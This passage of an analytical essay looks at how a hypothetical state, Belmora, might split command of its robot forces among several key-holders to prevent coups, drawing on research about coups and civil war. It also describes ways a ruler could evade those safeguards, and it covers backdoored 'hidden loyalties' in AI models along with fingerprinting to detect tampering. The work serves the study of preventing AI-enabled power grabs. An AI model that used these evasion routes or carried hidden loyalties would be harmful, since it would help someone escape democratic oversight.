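Most coup attempts do not start civil wars, but *How Coups Escalate to Civil War* (De Bruin, 2016) reports that about a quarter of civil wars begin with splits in the security forces after a failed coup. De Bruin argues that escalation is most likely where a state keeps several independent forces near the centers of power. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963 and another in 1965 that turned into a civil war. If Belmora's guard and army both keep their robots in the capital, they create the conditions that De Bruin considers most dangerous.

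### Why divided forces can encourage rebellion

Counterbalancing may also make rebellion more likely far from the capital. Jonathan Powell found in *Trading coups for civil war* (2014) that African states with more counterweights were more likely to experience civil conflict.

His later study, *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* (2017), covers authoritarian regimes in 107 countries from 1971 to 2011, with 2,392 yearly observations. It counts conflicts that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year and excludes events that were really coups. Its index of how many ground forces could fight off a coup, which takes account of their size, ranges from 1 to 5.6, with a median of 1.6.

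For a regime that scored 3 on the division index and had median values on the other factors, the predicted chance that a conflict would begin in a given year was 1.5 percent. It rose to 2.7 percent when the predicted chance of a coup attempt was 10 percent, and to 5.8 percent when that chance was 20 percent. In the study's first model, each additional point on the index multiplies the odds of conflict by about 1.6 at a coup risk of 10 percent, and by about 3.5 at 20 percent. Division makes no clear difference when there is no risk of a coup.

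Jonathan Powell argues that rulers who fear a coup keep their best troops at home. In 2014, by some reports, up to 30,000 Iraqi soldiers fled from 800 Islamic State fighters. Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki had an elite force of 10,000 under his direct control, but when rumors of a coup spread that August, he deployed elite troops throughout Baghdad. By contrast, when Iranian troops came within about 100 kilometers of Baghdad in the 1980s, Saddam Hussein sent the Republican Guard to fight them, which helped turn the war in Iraq's favor.

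Belmora's president would face a similar choice if rebels seized a northern province. If he sent his machines there, they would remain under his control, but the chief of staff's fleet would be the strongest in the capital until they returned.

### Forces divided by task

A country can have several forces without intending them to fight one another. In *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, Dworschak (2020) distinguishes counterbalancing from *differentiation*, which means dividing forces by task. India, for example, has separate forces for fighting foreign armies and for fighting insurgents, and its risk of a coup is low.

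The study covers 144 violent and nonviolent campaigns in 91 countries from 1981 to 2006, with 928 yearly observations. Dworschak recorded whether any part of the security forces openly joined the opposition. To measure differentiation, he used the index

2√*j* + Σ*s*²,

where *j* is the number of forces and *s* is each one's share of all personnel. A single force scores 3. Five forces score almost 5 if one has 70 percent of the personnel and the others share the rest equally. Unequal sizes raise the score because a small specialized unit would be a poor counterweight to a large army.

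Where coup risk was very low, the predicted chance of defection in a campaign-year fell from 76 percent at a score of 3 to 14 percent at a score of 5, a reduction of about 95 percent in the odds. At the median level of coup risk, the coefficients imply that the odds fell by nearly three-quarters. At very high coup risk, a higher score probably made defection more likely, though this is less certain.

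Dworschak argues that well-equipped specialists stay with the government because they expect to defeat an uprising. In Tunisia, President Habib Bourguiba funded the army well and had separate police forces trained for unrest. The army resented being called in against uprisings in 1978 and 1984, but it obeyed. His successor, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, kept the army small and underfunded. In 2011, units without the training or equipment to face mass protests were among those that defected.

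The study concerns defection, so it doesn't show whether differentiation prevents coups or civil wars. Its explanation, that troops desert because they expect to lose, doesn't apply to machines. Dividing control by task could still limit a plotter, because the key-holder for a fleet of coastal patrol boats, for example, could contribute little to an attack on the presidential palace.

How much protection comes from dividing robots by task depends on how easily someone can change what they do. Forethought warns that what robots can do matters more than what they are meant to do, because a plotter could quickly repurpose general-purpose robots. If a software update could turn Belmora's border robots into riot police overnight, the division would provide little protection.

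### Five key-holders who disagree

Suppose five people hold keys to Belmora's 30,000 machines: the president, the defense minister, the interior minister, the chief of staff and the speaker of parliament. When the crowd fills the square, the two ministers side with the president, while the chief of staff and the speaker oppose him.

If any three key-holders can command the whole force, the president's side gets all of it. If four must agree, neither side can use the machines. If each key-holder commands a fifth of the machines, the president's side has 18,000 and his opponents have 12,000. Machines make up three-quarters of the country's total force, so the two sides have 45 and 30 percent of it. Those shares are enough for the president to stay in power and for his opponents to fight. If four-fifths of the human units defect, as in the earlier example, each side has exactly half the force.

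| Rule | Coup | Uprising | Defense against invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any three command the whole force | Three plotters get every machine | One minister who changes sides takes the whole force away from the president | The machines can fight even if two key-holders are dead or missing |
| Four must agree | Three plotters can't use the machines, but two can stop them from resisting a coup by soldiers | Two dissenters keep the machines out of the square | An enemy who kills or captures two key-holders disables the force |
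| Each commands a fifth | A lone plotter gets a fifth, which could be enough if the other fleets do nothing | Some machines may attack the crowd while others defend it | Fleets can act at once, but key-holders may keep some at home to guard against rivals |

If *k* of *n* key-holders must agree, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block an order. With five key-holders, any three can block an order if three must agree, and any two can if four must agree.

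Requiring more approvals reduces misuse but also makes defense less reliable. Suppose five key-holders decide independently, and each has an even chance of approving an illegal order. The order goes through 50 percent of the time if three must approve and 19 percent of the time if four must. Now suppose an enemy invades, and each key-holder has a 90 percent chance of being reachable and approving a response. The response goes ahead 99 percent of the time if three must approve and 92 percent of the time if four must.

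The key-holders' independence matters at least as much as their number. If the president can dismiss both ministers and they always approve his orders, he alone controls the force under the rule of three. Under the rule of four, he also needs either the chief of staff or the speaker. If each of those two has an even chance of approving an illegal order, he succeeds 75 percent of the time instead of 19 percent.

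In an uprising, the rule of three could produce something like a cohesive defection. If the interior minister joins the president's opponents, they gain every machine at once and the president has none. But this would depend on one person, whom the president could also bribe or threaten. Under the rule of four, the human quarter of the force decides the crisis. If most of it defects, the president falls without any machines fighting, but he may survive if he has filled it with loyalists.

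If each key-holder controls a fifth of the machines, those who sympathize with the protesters face a dilemma. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* argues that defectors help a nonviolent movement more by telling their stories than by adding firepower. Armed protection makes it easier for loyal forces to justify repression and could lead to civil war. The chief of staff and the speaker might therefore keep their 12,000 machines in the depots and publicly explain why. But the president's side would still have 45 percent of the force, which is more than he needs to hold on, so the dissenters might help him win by avoiding a war.

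Belmora could use different rules for different purposes. Border machines might have standing permission to fire on an invading army, while any deployment in the capital would need four approvals. This would speed up defense, but the president might try to avoid the approvals by claiming that the protesters were foreign agents. A limit based on location would be harder to evade than one based on who the enemy was, as long as nobody could falsify the machines' position.

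### Whether a ruler could remove the rules first

A president who wanted to seize power could try to abolish the rule of four before a crisis. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards, but give several reasons why the safeguards might still help.

Some safeguards can't be removed without other people's consent. A government can't change an AI company's terms of service by itself, and officials who would lose influence may resist a change to the command rules. Safeguards that barely reduce speed or productivity are also harder to justify removing. Many people who might seize power are probably opportunists, who would act only if they happened to control enough machines. Before anyone knows who will be in a position to take power, even strong leaders have reason to support limits that protect them from others.

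The argument from contracts looks weaker after the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, because the department could not make the company drop its two restrictions but could buy AI from competitors. The argument about opportunism seems stronger, because a president who unexpectedly loses an election may not have the weeks he needs to change the command system. The appeal to leaders' uncertainty works best early, before one of them is in office and knows who holds the keys.

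If four key-holders must also approve any change to the rules, the president has to persuade or replace one of his opponents. Either move could warn the others, but it might also set off the conflict the rules were meant to prevent. A chief of staff who expects to lose his key next month has a reason to use it now. De Bruin's finding about new counterweights suggests officers may react this way, though what explains the finding is uncertain.

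The president could also evade the rule without repealing it. He might wait for key-holders to retire and replace them with relatives, or buy thousands of "agricultural" robots that the rule doesn't cover. To prevent this, Belmora would need to limit who can appoint key-holders and apply the rule to any machine that could quickly become a weapon. A dictator with a compliant parliament and courts would face little resistance to any of these tactics.

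### Handing the force to a new government

Suppose the president and both ministers flee abroad with working credentials, and parliament recognizes the speaker as acting president. He has legal authority, but he can't yet rely on the machines.

If commanding the whole force takes three of the five keys, the exiles can still do it from abroad. If it takes four, neither the exiles nor the speaker and the chief of staff can. If each key controls a fifth of the force, the new government has 12,000 machines and the exiles have 18,000. The new government therefore needs a way to cancel the exiles' keys without their approval. Belmora could attach each key to an office, so that appointing a new defense minister automatically cancels the old minister's access. This would still work only if the officials who manage the credentials accepted the appointment.

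If nobody could cancel the keys remotely, technicians might have to reinstall the software by hand. If 100 technicians could each reset 10 robots a day, a fleet of 30,000 would take 30 days. In the meantime, the new government would have to control the depots and rely on human police. An off-switch that the exiles could not override would let the government shut down machines it did not yet trust.

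The government would also need to know whether the AI had hidden loyalties. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of each model immediately after training and storing copies in several safe places. Inspectors could compare the fingerprint with the model in Belmora's robots to find out whether anyone had altered it since training. This would not reveal a loyalty inserted during training, so the government would still need independent audits.

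If a new government gives keys to its supporters, people who kept theirs through the crisis might fear losing status. According to Hamilton College, De Bruin studied Burundi and Guinea-Bissau and argues that bringing former enemies into the state after a civil war can increase the risk of a coup, because existing elites have the same fear.

Suppose instead that the president had left and the other four key-holders had stayed. A new president takes over his key, and the government adds two opposition leaders as key-holders and requires five approvals out of seven. Under the old rule of three, the two ministers and the chief of staff could command the whole force together. Under the new rule they would need two more people, so they might act before the change takes effect. But the new rule would also let any three key-holders block an order, which might reassure the ministers and the chief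 of staff that the new government could not easily use the machines against them.

Even after a successful handover, the next president could use the machines as the last one did. Belmora could make the government depend on people again by reducing the automated share of its force. In the earlier example, the president could survive mass defection once machines made up 25 percent of the force. To stay below that level in a force equivalent to 40,000 officers, Belmora would need fewer than 10,000 machines and more than 30,000 people. It has about 10,000 people now, so it would have to recruit and train at least 20,000 more, relying heavily on the machines in the meantime.
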